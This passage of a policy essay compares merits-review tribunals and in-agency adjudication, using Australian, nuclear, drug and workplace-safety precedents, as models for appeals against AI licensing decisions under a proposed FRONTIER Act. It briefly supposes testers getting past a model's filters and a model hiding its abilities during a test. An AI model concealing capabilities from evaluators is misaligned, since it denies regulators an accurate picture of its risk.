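Parliament responded with the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act 1975, and the tribunal opened on 1 July 1976. It took over tax disputes in 1986 and absorbed the migration, refugee and social security tribunals in 2015. A later review found that the merger had increased the tribunal's workload and forced very different procedures together.

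The tribunal also lost public trust over appointments. When the Labor government announced in December 2022 that it would abolish the tribunal, it said previous governments had appointed at least 85 people with close links to the Liberal Party. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it on 14 October 2024, under a statute that requires members to be selected on merit. A government that wanted to control AI approvals could do so as easily by choosing the tribunal's members as by choosing the regulator's, so the appointment rules matter as much as the tribunal's power to substitute its own decision.

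Hall & Wilcox's *Administrative Review Tribunal* reports that the new tribunal covers decisions made under more than 400 federal laws. The tribunal has no general power to review government decisions. It can review a decision only where a law allows it, and the Administrative Review Tribunal (2025) lists these provisions by Act. An AI licensing law would need its own provision for review.

Australia gives this work to tribunals partly because its constitution reserves federal judicial power for courts and largely keeps courts out of administration. In 1922 Parliament created a Board of Appeal to give taxpayers a cheap alternative to litigation. The High Court struck it down in 1925 because it was exercising judicial power without being a court. Parliament then renamed it the Board of Review, gave it the tax commissioner's powers and provided that its decisions would count as his. The High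 Court accepted the new board in 1926, when Justice Higgins described it as "a mere piece of administrative machinery". The 1975 Act took the same approach, so the law treated a decision substituted by the tribunal as the official's own.

The device had a drawback, because the High Court held in 1959 that the board could not make the commissioner set out his case as if he were a party to a lawsuit, though it could ask for his help. Statute now requires agencies to produce their documents to the tribunal and assist it.

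Even without the constitutional obstacle, the Kerr Committee would have chosen a tribunal. According to Blayden, it wanted some members with experience of administration, because the work would mainly involve finding facts and correcting unjust uses of discretion. It also thought that a tribunal could take government policy into account directly, after officials had explained it in evidence. The first reason is strong in AI cases, because someone who has run model evaluations could sit on a tribunal and help decide the case, whereas in court that person could only be a witness.

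An American version would face a different constitutional problem. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could not make decisions that were final within the executive branch, and it allowed the Patent Office's director to review them. If a tribunal's decisions on AI licences were final in the same sense, the president would probably have to nominate its members and the Senate confirm them. Otherwise a superior official would need the power to review those decisions, which would return the developer's case to the administration that refused the licence.

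### What the tribunal has to decide

Two cases from 1979 defined the tribunal's relationship with ministers. The immigration minister had ordered the deportation of Mr Drake, an American, after a drug conviction. The tribunal upheld the deportation, giving great weight to the minister's policy. On 3 May 1979 the Federal Court of Australia set that decision aside because the tribunal had not made its own independent assessment. The tribunal had to ask whether the minister's decision was the "correct or preferable one on the material before the Tribunal", not whether he had decided well on the papers he had.

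The case then went to Justice Brennan, the tribunal's president. In *Drake (No 2)* he said that the tribunal was free to depart from ministerial policy, but should generally apply it unless the policy was unlawful or there were "cogent reasons to the contrary". He was particularly concerned about consistency, because if each member of the tribunal followed a personal view of deportation, the result would depend on who heard the case. He applied the policy and upheld the deportation.

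*Drake (No 2)* removes much of the worry that a tribunal would invent its own attitude to AI risk. If a minister had publicly adopted the 25% limit, the tribunal would normally refuse a model that it found to be above the limit, even if its members would have chosen 35%. They would spend their time on whether the model exceeded the limit. The Administrative Review Council distinguishes government or ministerial policy statements from departmental guidance and the opinions of officials. The tribunal would therefore have less reason to follow a limit that the regulator's scientists had set in an internal manual.

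The *Shi* case decided which evidence the tribunal could use. Nelson Shi was a migration agent, paid to help people with visa applications. In July 2003 his regulator found 98 breaches of its code of conduct and cancelled his registration. Seventeen days later the tribunal stayed the cancellation, on the condition that another agent supervised him and that he did no work on protection visas, which are for refugees and had caused most of his trouble. In April 2005 the tribunal published its own findings, which put the number of breaches at 51. That September it also considered his two years of supervised work, which showed no sign of a new breach, and replaced the cancellation with a caution. It would lift the caution after three more years under the same two restrictions.

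The regulator argued that the tribunal should have asked whether Mr Shi was fit to practise in July 2003. All five High Court judges rejected that argument. Justices Hayne and Heydon said the tribunal's task was "to do over again" what the official did, rather than to look for a mistake in it. The tribunal decides on the facts at the time of its own decision, unless the licensing statute ties the question to a particular date, as some pension laws do.

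For AI models, this would matter most after a developer had repaired a safeguard. Suppose a regulator suspends a model in March because testers can get past its filters, and the developer fixes the fault in May. On judicial review, a judge would ask whether the March suspension was lawful. A merits tribunal sitting in June could consider whether the repaired model should return to the market, if the statute treated it as the same model. Justice Kirby pointed out that later events may also count against an applicant, as the discovery in April of a second way past the filters would.

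Mr Shi's stay also let him show how he behaved under supervision, and that evidence helped save his registration. A tribunal could similarly let a few vetted customers use a suspended model, with monitoring, and consider the results in its final decision. This would be far riskier if the regulator feared a single catastrophic misuse, since months without an incident would be little evidence of how dangerous the model was.

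The tribunal's power to substitute a decision did not end Mr Shi's dispute quickly. The regulator appealed on points of law and won twice in the Federal Court, but the High Court restored the tribunal's decision on 30 July 2008, about a month before the restrictions were due to end.

### Which AI decisions the 1999 guidance would exclude

The Administrative Review Council presumes that a person should be able to seek merits review of a decision likely to affect their interests, unless there is a good reason to the contrary. Refusing to let a company sell its main product would clearly affect the company's interests. The Council lists two kinds of decision that are by nature unsuitable for review and twelve factors that may justify excluding a decision from it. The second and third columns below apply them to AI models.

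| Exclusion | Nearest AI decision | Would it prevent merits review? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of general application | A risk limit for all frontier models | Yes, but not of its application to one model |
| Automatic results | A refusal that the law requires above a fixed test score | Partly, since the tribunal could still check the score |
| Preliminary steps | An order to submit a model for testing | Yes |
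| Starting court proceedings | Suing a developer for a penalty | Yes |
| Sharing out a finite resource | Places in an oversubscribed testing scheme | Probably, but a model licence is not such a resource |
| Access to parliamentary or court records | None | No |
| High political content | A minister's ban on national security grounds | Possibly |
| Law enforcement | An investigation into stolen model weights | Yes |
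| Major financial decisions | None directly | No |
| Delegations and appointments | Choosing a laboratory to run the regulator's tests | Yes |
| Recommendations | A testing institute's advice to the regulator | Yes, unless the advice settles the result |
| No useful remedy | An emergency order lasting a few weeks | Possibly |
| Extensive public inquiries | An approval that follows public hearings | Possibly |
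| Very small stakes | Refusal to waive a small fee | Yes |

Almost none of these exclusions apply to an ordinary refusal by a regulator. The exclusion for political decisions is the most serious threat to review, because governments have defended their restrictions on AI models as matters of national security. The Council would not let a minister exempt a whole licensing power from review for that reason. It suggests that the minister issue a certificate for each decision, state the basis for excluding it and table the certificate in Parliament. The exclusion would take effect only from the day of tabling.

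The letter that shut down Fable 5 might have qualified for such a certificate, since the Commerce Secretary signed it himself and relied on national security. He wrote privately to one company, but a certificate would have required him to tell legislators openly that he was removing the company's right to review.

An emergency order might end before a tribunal could hold a full hearing. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last at most 45. The Council accepts that review may be pointless once a decision has had its effect, but warns against applying this exception too broadly, because a tribunal can hear urgent cases and order stays. An approval can be harder to undo than a ban. If a regulator permits the public release of model weights, a tribunal that disagrees a month later cannot recover the copies people have downloaded.

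The exclusion for public inquiries protects decisions that would be slow and expensive to make twice. In *Alconbury*, the House of Lords relied on a public inquiry when it held that judicial review was enough, and the Council's reasoning supports a similar conclusion. A government that gave developers and the public a proper hearing before each approval would therefore have a better argument for not offering tribunal review afterwards.

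A regulator could also avoid review by never reaching a decision. It could keep a model off the market by ordering one round of tests after another, and because these orders are preliminary steps, the developer would have no refusal to challenge. The statute could deal with this by treating a failure to decide by a deadline as a refusal. The Council offers some support for this, because it would allow review when an official refuses to extend a statutory deadline and the refusal has real consequences for the applicant.

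The exclusion for major financial decisions covers choices such as whether to approve a stock exchange. A minister making such a decision has to weigh complex facts and competing policies, consult experts and answer politically for the result, and may have to act quickly to protect market confidence. A government could argue that most of this also applies to approving a frontier model, and might ask for a similar exclusion. But the Council considers the exclusion rare even for finance, and again prefers certificates for individual decisions.

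The Council holds that expert decisions should be open to review. When someone argued that the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal knew its field too well to need a reviewer, the Council replied that experts' findings also need checking and that the government could appoint experts to the reviewing body. It would extend review to any outside expert opinion the decision-maker had used. The reviewing tribunal would therefore consider a testing institute's report as part of the case against the model, even though a developer could not challenge the report separately.

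Licences for private assessors would also be reviewable. The Council considers decisions to grant a professional qualification, such as approval to act as an auditor, suitable for review, but not decisions to choose someone for a particular job. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act resemble auditors. Under the Council's approach, an organisation that lost its licence could have the decision made again, whereas the bill allows it only ordinary judicial review.

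### Genetically modified organisms and medicines

The closest working comparison is Australia's licensing of genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The Gene Technology Act 2000, in the version on the Federal Register of Legislation (2016), forbids dealings with a GMO without a licence, subject to exceptions. It also divides the work in a way that suits merits review. A council of ministers can issue policy principles, and the Gene Technology Regulator cannot grant a licence that conflicts with them. Otherwise the regulator decides each application independently, and must refuse a licence unless satisfied that the risks to people and the environment can be managed.

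A dissatisfied applicant or licence holder can take the regulator's decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Parliament amended the Act when it created the tribunal, and FoodLegal's *Cth Gene Technology Act 2000* (2000) dates the amended version from 14 October 2024, the tribunal's first day. The tribunal has the regulator's powers, subject to the same limits, so it could disagree with the regulator about whether a modified crop would spread but could not license the crop in breach of a ministerial principle.

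The range of reviewable decisions is wide. South Australia has a parallel Act for the same regulator, and the state's civil and administrative tribunal, SACAT, lists the decisions it can review under that Act. They include refusing a licence, imposing a condition, and varying, suspending or cancelling a licence. They also include refusing to certify a laboratory or accredit an organisation, and refusing to consider an application because the applicant is unsuitable.

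An AI law could adopt almost the same list. Review of conditions would help a developer that could release a model only to approved customers, as with Mythos 5. Review of suitability would cover disputes in which officials accept the model but distrust the company, as in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

GMO licensing also shows that governments do not always apply the exclusion for extensive inquiries. The regulator invites public comment before it licenses a release into the environment, yet the applicant can still have the decision made again. The comparison with AI is weaker on timing, because a crop usually goes through several years of contained trials and changes little while a tribunal considers it, whereas a developer may replace a frontier model within months.

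The tribunal replaced a technical decision in a case about medicines. In November 2011 the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator, decided to cancel the registration of painkillers containing dextropropoxyphene, an opioid that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Regulators in Europe and the United States had already moved to take the drug off the market. The supplier, Aspen Pharmacare, went through the internal reconsideration that Australian medicines law requires and then applied to the tribunal. In 2013 the tribunal set the cancellation aside and kept the products available under strict conditions on prescribing and dispensing.

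Supporters of merits review see this case as an example of how the system should work. The tribunal had options other than a ban or unrestricted sale, and it could impose conditions itself instead of asking the regulator to reconsider them. Opponents can also cite the case, because the tribunal decided more than the partly factual question of whether doctors could prescribe the drug safely under tighter rules. It also decided whether the pain relief justified the remaining danger, and its members had no obvious advantage over the regulator in judging what risk was acceptable.

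### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that tribunal members have no democratic mandate, so voters cannot remove one who approves a dangerous model. Supporters reply that the tribunal is part of the executive and uses powers that Parliament gave it. Justice Smithers called the tribunal "an instrument of government administration" in a judgment from the same day as *Drake*. Ministers can tell it what level of risk they accept, and if they dislike a decision, they can state their policy more firmly or ask Parliament to change the law.

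This reply works well only if ministers have stated a policy. The Administrative Review Council thinks that a power without statutory criteria may be even more suitable for merits review, because principles will emerge as the tribunal decides cases. That is reasonable for a power used hundreds of times a year, since one bad decision does limited harm, but the first AI licensing case might concern the most capable model in the world. If the statute said only that models must be "safe", and no minister had defined the word, the tribunal would have to choose the acceptable level of risk. Supporters of merits review should therefore want the legislature or a minister to set that level first, as the ministers' council can for GMOs.

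Critics also object to paying for the same work twice, especially as a disappointed party can still go to court afterwards on a point of law. Supporters reply in part that the tribunal starts with the regulator's file and can confine the hearing to the points in dispute. Tribunal review may also make court proceedings less common. Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Federal court reviews decision to grant Rio Tinto Shipping variation* notes that an Australian court may refuse judicial review if another law already provides adequate review.

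Supporters add that merits review improves later decisions, because officials learn from the tribunal's reasons. The argument is strongest for decisions that officials make in large numbers, such as those on pensions and visas. A frontier AI regulator might decide only a dozen cases a year, each about a model with different abilities, so it would learn less from each ruling. Each hearing would also cost far more than one about a pension or visa.

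The last objection is that merits review gives rich applicants a second chance. *Shi* strengthens the worry that a large developer would treat the regulator's process as a rehearsal, because it could bring new experts and a new trial to the tribunal. And if only developers can apply, the tribunal will correct overly strict refusals but never overly generous approvals.

A tribunal can prevent some of this by sending new evidence to the regulator before accepting it. In *Shi*, Justice Kirby noted that the tribunal lacked some of the regulator's powers of investigation and that this might be a reason to remit a case, as it often would be for AI models. If a developer produced a new trial at the hearing, the regulator's laboratory could try to repeat it, and the tribunal could then make the final decision using both results. This would remove the developer's advantage of surprise, but the developer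 would wait longer for its licence.

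## The view that one agency can make policy and decide cases if the roles are separated inside it

American law already provides something close to merits review, usually inside the agency that made the first decision. When one of a federal agency's own judges rules on a case, the head of the agency can generally reconsider the facts, the law and the policy and replace the ruling. Defenders of this arrangement agree with supporters of an independent tribunal that a disputed refusal deserves a second full decision, but they think the regulator can make that decision itself if the staff who tested the model or argued against it are kept separate from the people who decide.

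### Why American agencies do both jobs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, writes rules about deceptive practices, votes to charge companies with breaking the law, and then decides whether they broke it. Congress has given many other regulators a similar combination of powers since the late nineteenth century.

One reason to keep both roles in one agency is consistency. If the regulator that set the 25% limit in the invented case also hears the appeals, it can give "novice" the same meaning in its rules, tests and decisions. A separate tribunal might choose another meaning, and developers would have to design their trials without knowing which meaning would prevail. In *The Administrative Process* (1938), James Landis, a New Deal regulator, put more weight on expertise, which defenders of judicial review also stress.

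An agency can also learn from cases before it commits to a rule. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court let agencies develop policy case by case, partly because they cannot foresee every problem. A regulator that had never seen a model hide its abilities during a test could hardly write a detailed rule about it, but it could decide the first few cases on their facts and write the rule afterwards. The House of Lords accepted a similar mixture of roles in *Alconbury*, though it relied heavily on the minister's accountability to Parliament.

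In 1937, a committee advising President Roosevelt complained that the same agency commissioners acted as both prosecutors and judges. Congress responded in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 by separating the staff who prosecute cases from those who judge them, while keeping both in the same agency.

### How a contested case moves through an agency

The Act's full procedure applies only if another statute requires a hearing "on the record". Suppose such a statute let an AI regulator suspend licences, and the regulator's enforcement staff wanted to suspend one because testers had got past the licensed model's safeguards.

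The staff would first have to tell the developer what they alleged. At the hearing, both sides could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses where the facts required it, and the decision could rest only on the resulting record. The staff would carry the burden of proof because they were asking for the suspension.

An administrative law judge would normally preside. The agency employs these judges, but it cannot rate their performance, and it can dismiss them only if a separate body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, finds good cause. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) counts about 1,900 such judges in the federal government, nearly 1,600 of whom hear disability claims at the Social Security Administration. Few, if any, administrative law judges have experience evaluating AI models.

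Under the separation of functions, staff who investigated or argued the case may not advise the judge, or later the agency head, except openly as witnesses or lawyers. The judge may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact, and may not work under a supervisor who prosecutes cases.

Either side could then appeal to the head of the agency, who has all the powers of the first decision-maker and could prefer the developer's test even if the judge had rejected it. The developer could then go to court, which would decide questions of law for itself but accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Supreme Court said that the evidence for an agency's findings may be less substantial when the agency's own judge heard the witnesses and reached the opposite conclusion. The judge's ruling can therefore help a developer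 in court even after the agency head has overturned it.

Two exemptions weaken the separation for AI models. The separation does not bind agency heads, so a commissioner can vote to start a case and later vote on the result. It also does not apply to applications for initial licences, which Congress considered closer to making policy than to judging conduct. If a developer applied to release a new model, the scientists who ran the regulator's test could privately advise the official deciding the application. An AI statute that relied on the 1946 Act would give the strongest protection to developers that already had a licence, unless Congress wrote a separate rule for first applications.

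### *Withrow v. Larkin* and the test for bias

The Constitution requires less separation than the Act. Wisconsin's medical licensing board investigated whether Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor operate and split fees improperly. After an investigative hearing, the board planned a second hearing at which the same members would decide whether to suspend his licence, but a federal court stopped the board from holding it.

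In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that the board's members were honest and could keep an open mind, and it compared them to judges who issue an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. To overcome that presumption, someone alleging bias has to show that, given ordinary human weaknesses, the combination of roles creates too great a risk of prejudgment. The Court did not rule out that the facts of a particular case could show this.

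An official's words and actions in a case can supply such facts. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the chairman of the FTC gave a speech that seemed to condemn the company's advertising while its appeal was before him. The D.C. Circuit held that he should not have taken part in the decision. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a state's chief justice could not sit in a death penalty case because he had approved the request for that sentence when he was district attorney.

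A developer's challenge would therefore fail if it showed only that the regulator had tested the model and then judged it. The developer would have a much stronger claim if the official deciding its appeal had already told reporters that the model was a cyber weapon.

### Nuclear licensing boards

Nuclear power is the closest American comparison, because officials have to predict rare disasters from technical evidence and the public may suffer if they are wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress ended that arrangement in 1974. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that the Energy Department now handles promotion, while a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets safety standards and grants licences. The Commerce Department has no such division for AI. It runs a programme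 to promote American AI exports and also issued the letter that shut down Fable 5.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within eighteen months. Under the rules in place before the order, the NRC's staff examined an application for a reactor and published a notice inviting requests for a hearing. A challenger usually had 60 days to show a personal stake, such as living near the site, and to raise at least one specific objection supported by facts or expert opinion. A general fear of radiation was not enough. If staff refused the licence, the applicant could also demand a hearing. The company Oklo did not pursue one in 2022 after staff refused its application for lack of safety information, and planned a new application instead.

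A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears the dispute. One member is an expert in legal procedure, and the other two usually have technical qualifications, so a physicist or engineer can question the witnesses and vote on the result. The applicant must prove that its reactor meets the standards. The NRC's rules keep staff who argue a case from privately advising the board or the commissioners, even on a first licence, where the 1946 Act does not require this separation.

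The losing party can ask the commissioners to review the board's decision. The commissioners may take up a case because of a legal error, a clearly mistaken finding of fact or an important question of policy. They can decide the matter afresh, but they normally accept the board's factual findings.

A party can go to a federal appeals court only after that, and the decision about who may intervene affects who counts as a party. Texas and Fasken, a landowner, objected to a licence for storing spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas had only submitted comments, and the NRC had refused to let Fasken intervene. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that neither was a party entitled to challenge the licence, although Fasken had been able to contest its exclusion separately. If an AI law copied this system, a strict test for joining the hearing would also keep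 outsiders from challenging the licence in court.

Licensing boards have sometimes shown independence. In 2010 the Energy Department tried to withdraw its application for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the Obama administration opposed. A board refused because it read the governing statute as requiring a decision on the application. The commissioners split evenly over whether to overturn the ruling, but they told the board to suspend the case for lack of money. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to resume the case. The board had applied the law against the government's wishes, but its superiors still controlled whether the case continued.

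### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settles most disputes over new medicines without anything like a court trial. If its reviewers find an application inadequate, they send the company a letter listing the faults. The company can run another study and apply again, or appeal to progressively more senior FDA officials. The agency aims to answer these appeals within 30 days. Appeals normally use the data already on file, and new data go back to the reviewers.

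A company can request a formal hearing, but the FDA can refuse one unless there is a genuine dispute of fact. Few companies insist on one, since they will need the same reviewers' cooperation on their next drug. Vanda Pharmaceuticals, which applied in 2018 to market its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag, did insist, but the FDA rejected the application in 2024 without a hearing. The D.C. Circuit set that rejection aside in August 2025 because the agency had not dealt adequately with the company's evidence.

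Agency staff can also use internal appeals to challenge an approval. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease although her reviewers thought the evidence too weak. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed, but the commissioner let Woodcock's decision stand. Unger was able to contest the approval, but the final decision stayed with managers who had an interest in the agency's relations with patients and companies.

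The FDA's method would be faster than a licensing board for most AI disputes, because developers and testers could fix a safeguard and retest it without lawyers. It would work poorly when the two sides no longer trust each other, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Whether agencies favour their own side

The Wall Street Journal found in 2015 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had won against 90% of defendants in contested cases before its own judges and 69% in federal court from October 2010 to March 2015. The newspaper also found that the SEC's commissioners had ruled for the agency against 53 of the 56 defendants whose appeals they decided from January 2010.

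The first comparison cannot show bias by itself, because the SEC chose where to bring each case. Suppose it won 95% of simple cases and 60% of hard ones, whoever the judge was. If 86% of its in-house cases were simple but only 26% of its court cases were, it would win about 90% in-house and 69% in court without any bias. These proportions are invented, but they show how much case selection could matter.

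Urska Velikonja, a law professor, examined this problem in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (2017). She used a larger set of enforcement cases from 2007 to 2015 and accounted for differences in the types of case each forum heard. She found no robust relationship between the forum and the outcome. Her study undermines the newspaper's comparison, but it cannot rule out bias. The SEC chose the forum for each case, possibly for reasons that researchers cannot observe, and only random assignment would remove that difficulty.

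Lillian McEwen, a former SEC judge, told the newspaper that the chief judge had criticised her for ruling too often for defendants. The SEC's inspector general investigated and found no evidence to support the claim of bias.

In 2022 the SEC disclosed a failure of its internal barriers. Enforcement staff had been able to open memos written by the lawyers who advised the commissioners on pending appeals. The SEC found the problem in more cases the following year and dismissed 42 proceedings. An AI regulator would face the same risk if the staff who test models shared a document system with the advisers to its judges.

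In 2015 Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, said that for almost two decades the commissioners had upheld every administrative judge's decision in favour of the staff and reversed every decision against them. The choice of strong cases cannot explain the reversals, because the judges and the commissioners had considered the same evidence. The commissioners had also voted to bring the charges. Maureen Ohlhausen, another commissioner, replied in 2016 that in the longer record since 1977 the FTC had sometimes dismissed its own complaints. The number of cases is small, and some of the reversals may have been right. But a developer would still have reason to doubt that officials who had authorised a case against it could judge the appeal with an open mind.

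### Separate agencies for rules and disputes

In a few fields, Congress has gone further and put the judges in another agency, an arrangement known as split enforcement. The Labor Department writes workplace safety rules, inspects employers and issues citations. If an employer contests a citation within 15 working days, an administrative law judge at the separate Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears the dispute. The three-member commission can review the judge's decision before the case reaches an appeals court.

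Pilots have a similar right of appeal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse, suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, but the National Transportation Safety Board hears the appeal and does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. A suspension or revocation normally does not take effect until the appeal is decided. In an emergency the FAA can ground the pilot at once, and the board then has 60 days to decide. This is a useful precedent for AI because it covers refusals as well as punishments and treats emergencies differently from ordinary cases.

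When one agency writes the rules and another decides cases, they may disagree about what a rule means. The Labor Department cited CF&I Steel after an inspector found that 28 employees had respirators that did not fit. The review commission threw out the citation because it thought the cited rule required training but did not cover fit. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts should defer to the Labor Department's interpretation if it was reasonable. The department had written the rule and saw how it worked in every workplace it inspected, whereas the commission saw only the cases that employers contested. The commission's job was to find facts and apply the rule much as a court would.

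*Martin* preserves most of the consistency that defenders of combined agencies want. In the invented case, the regulator would decide whether its rule counted people with a year's laboratory training as novices, and the separate agency would decide whether the participants had that training. The developer would probably lose its main argument, but it would do better claiming that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards by mistake. But since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous, so the regulator would be safer defining "novice" precisely.

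A separate body can also fail if its seats are left empty. The workplace safety commission needs two members to decide cases. It lost its quorum in April 2023, and two years later it had no members. Its judges could still rule, but parties could not get an appeal decided. The FDA's internal appeals have the underrated advantage of not depending on the Senate to confirm members of a small board.

### Appointments and juries

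The Constitution also limits who can decide these cases. An SEC judge fined Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for misleading investors about a retirement strategy he sold. SEC staff had selected the judge. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that such judges are officers of the United States, so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. Lucia received a new hearing before a different judge. An AI regulator could easily comply by having its head appoint the judges. If it didn't, developers could get otherwise sound decisions overturned.

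In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its own judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury trial in cases like those the old English courts of law heard, and a penalty meant to punish was a typical remedy in those courts. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision might endanger more than 200 statutes.

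The Court limited the damage on 4 June 2026, when it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's penalty procedure. The Commission had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay penalties of between $12 million and roughly $80 million for mishandling customers' location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court ruled eight to one for the Commission because the orders did not bind the companies. They could refuse to pay without incurring interest or any other sanction, and the government would then have to prove its case afresh to a jury. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026), a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, also stresses that the statute expressly guaranteed a trial before anyone could enforce the penalty.

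The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for the largest developers if they breach their assessment duties, and larger penalties for breaking an emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The government would have to sue in court for either penalty, and the developer could ask for a jury.

But a developer cannot dispute a final order in a penalty case, so a jury would decide only whether the developer had disobeyed it. The communications regulator's findings, by contrast, had no effect at the later trial. Courts would probably accept this limit on the jury's role for final orders. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who had broken wartime price controls, even though they could not dispute the controls at their trial, because Congress had let them do so in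 another court. The argument is weaker for a provisional order that lapses without a final order following it. As the bill is worded, the government might seek penalties for disobeying such an order even though no court had been able to review its lawfulness on ordinary grounds.

*Jarkesy* probably does not apply to a simple refusal to license a model, which imposes no penalty and does not resemble an old common-law claim. The Court also recognises an exception for "public rights", which the Congressional Research Service says covers subjects including foreign commerce, patents and public benefits. Export licences may fall within this exception. A developer whose licence the regulator revoked as a punishment would have a stronger argument for a jury trial, although courts have not settled the question.

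### The president's power to dismiss

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 is the most serious recent setback for this view. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, although a statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Six justices held that restriction unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the heads of independent agencies. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", and he expressly included the FTC's decisions in its own cases.

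Separation of functions can still keep an investigator from advising a judge, but it cannot stop a president from dismissing the commissioner who hears the final appeal because of how that commissioner might vote. In his Regulatory Review essay on nuclear safety, the law professor Jud Mathews concludes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now an ordinary executive agency. The president had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Mathews fears that the NRC will approve new reactors too quickly under pressure from the White House. Courts can still hold it to the statutory standard of adequate protection, but he doubts that judges are much better than a president at weighing technical trade-offs. They would also usually act only after the NRC had granted the licence.

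The ruling changes little for the Commerce Secretary's powers, because presidents could always dismiss cabinet members. It matters most to anyone proposing an independent AI commission.

The Court did not decide whether Tax Court and Court of Federal Claims judges can keep their protection from removal. The dissenting justices asked why Tax Court judges should be protected if deciding cases inside the executive branch is executive power. The Court also described *Wiener v. United States* (1958) as a case about a "solely adjudicatory body". *Wiener* had protected a commission that only decided compensation claims from the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the Court did not explicitly address officers whom agency heads appoint, a group that includes many administrative law judges.

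Lower courts disagree on how far administrative law judges can be protected from dismissal. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit held that judges at the National Labor Relations Board had too many layers of protection. According to The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Decision on NLRB ALJs Raises Constitutional Questions* (2025), the ruling also casts doubt on the protections for workplace safety judges. The newsletter Executive Functions reported that an Eleventh Circuit panel had rejected a challenge to the same good-cause rule as applied in another case. The Merit Systems Protection Board decides whether an agency has good cause to dismiss a judge, and in December 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the president could freely dismiss the board's members (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025)).

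That decision may help the judges against the complaint that several layers of protection separate them from the president, because removing the layers above them leaves only one. But courts disagree about whether they can remove layers themselves. Notice & Comment (2026) describes one judge who refused to choose which layer to remove because he considered that legislating. On 27 July 2026 Judge Mazzant in Texas held all the layers unconstitutional but thought a court could strike them and leave the rest of the statute in force.

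In his Regulatory Review essay, Samuel Estreicher, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Slaughter, suggests ways to preserve independent adjudicators. Congress could give them only advisory powers. He considers this the safest course legally, though it gives the parties less assurance of independence and might not attract good candidates. Congress could also have a new court appoint and discipline administrative law judges. Or it could turn agencies into bodies that only decide cases and whose orders have no force until a court enforces them.

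Estreicher's third option resembles split enforcement, but it would suit AI licensing poorly. He thinks the power to approve company mergers must remain under presidential control, and deciding whether a company may release a model seems more like approving a merger than settling a war claim. A body that only found the disputed facts, such as the true success rate in a laboratory trial, would be more likely to keep its protection, and the regulator would then use those findings to make the licensing decision.

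### The FRONTIER Act's hearing officer

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days or a week after the decision, whichever comes first, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls the procedure an "expedited administrative hearing". Because the Secretary heads a department, a hearing officer whom the Secretary personally appoints should satisfy *Lucia*.

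| Decision | Who hears the dispute | Who has the last word inside the executive | Are the staff who built the case kept out of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licence | Board of lawyers and technical experts | The NRC's commissioners | Yes, under the NRC's rules |
| Refusal of a new drug | Usually a more senior FDA official | FDA commissioner or a delegate | Mostly not in internal appeals |
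| Workplace safety citation | Judge at a separate agency | Separate review commission | Yes |
| Pilot's certificate | Judge at a separate agency | National Transportation Safety Board | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Secretary or an officer the Secretary designates | Secretary | The bill has no such rule |

The bill gives the developer the Secretary's evidence, which is an advantage over an internal FDA appeal. But it requires only a "hearing", not a hearing "on the record", so a court would probably not require the full procedure of the 1946 Act. The law would then not require the hearing officer to have technical training or protection from dismissal. Officials who had prepared the case against the model could privately advise the Secretary on the decision. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before making the finding for a final order, but can overrule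 that official.

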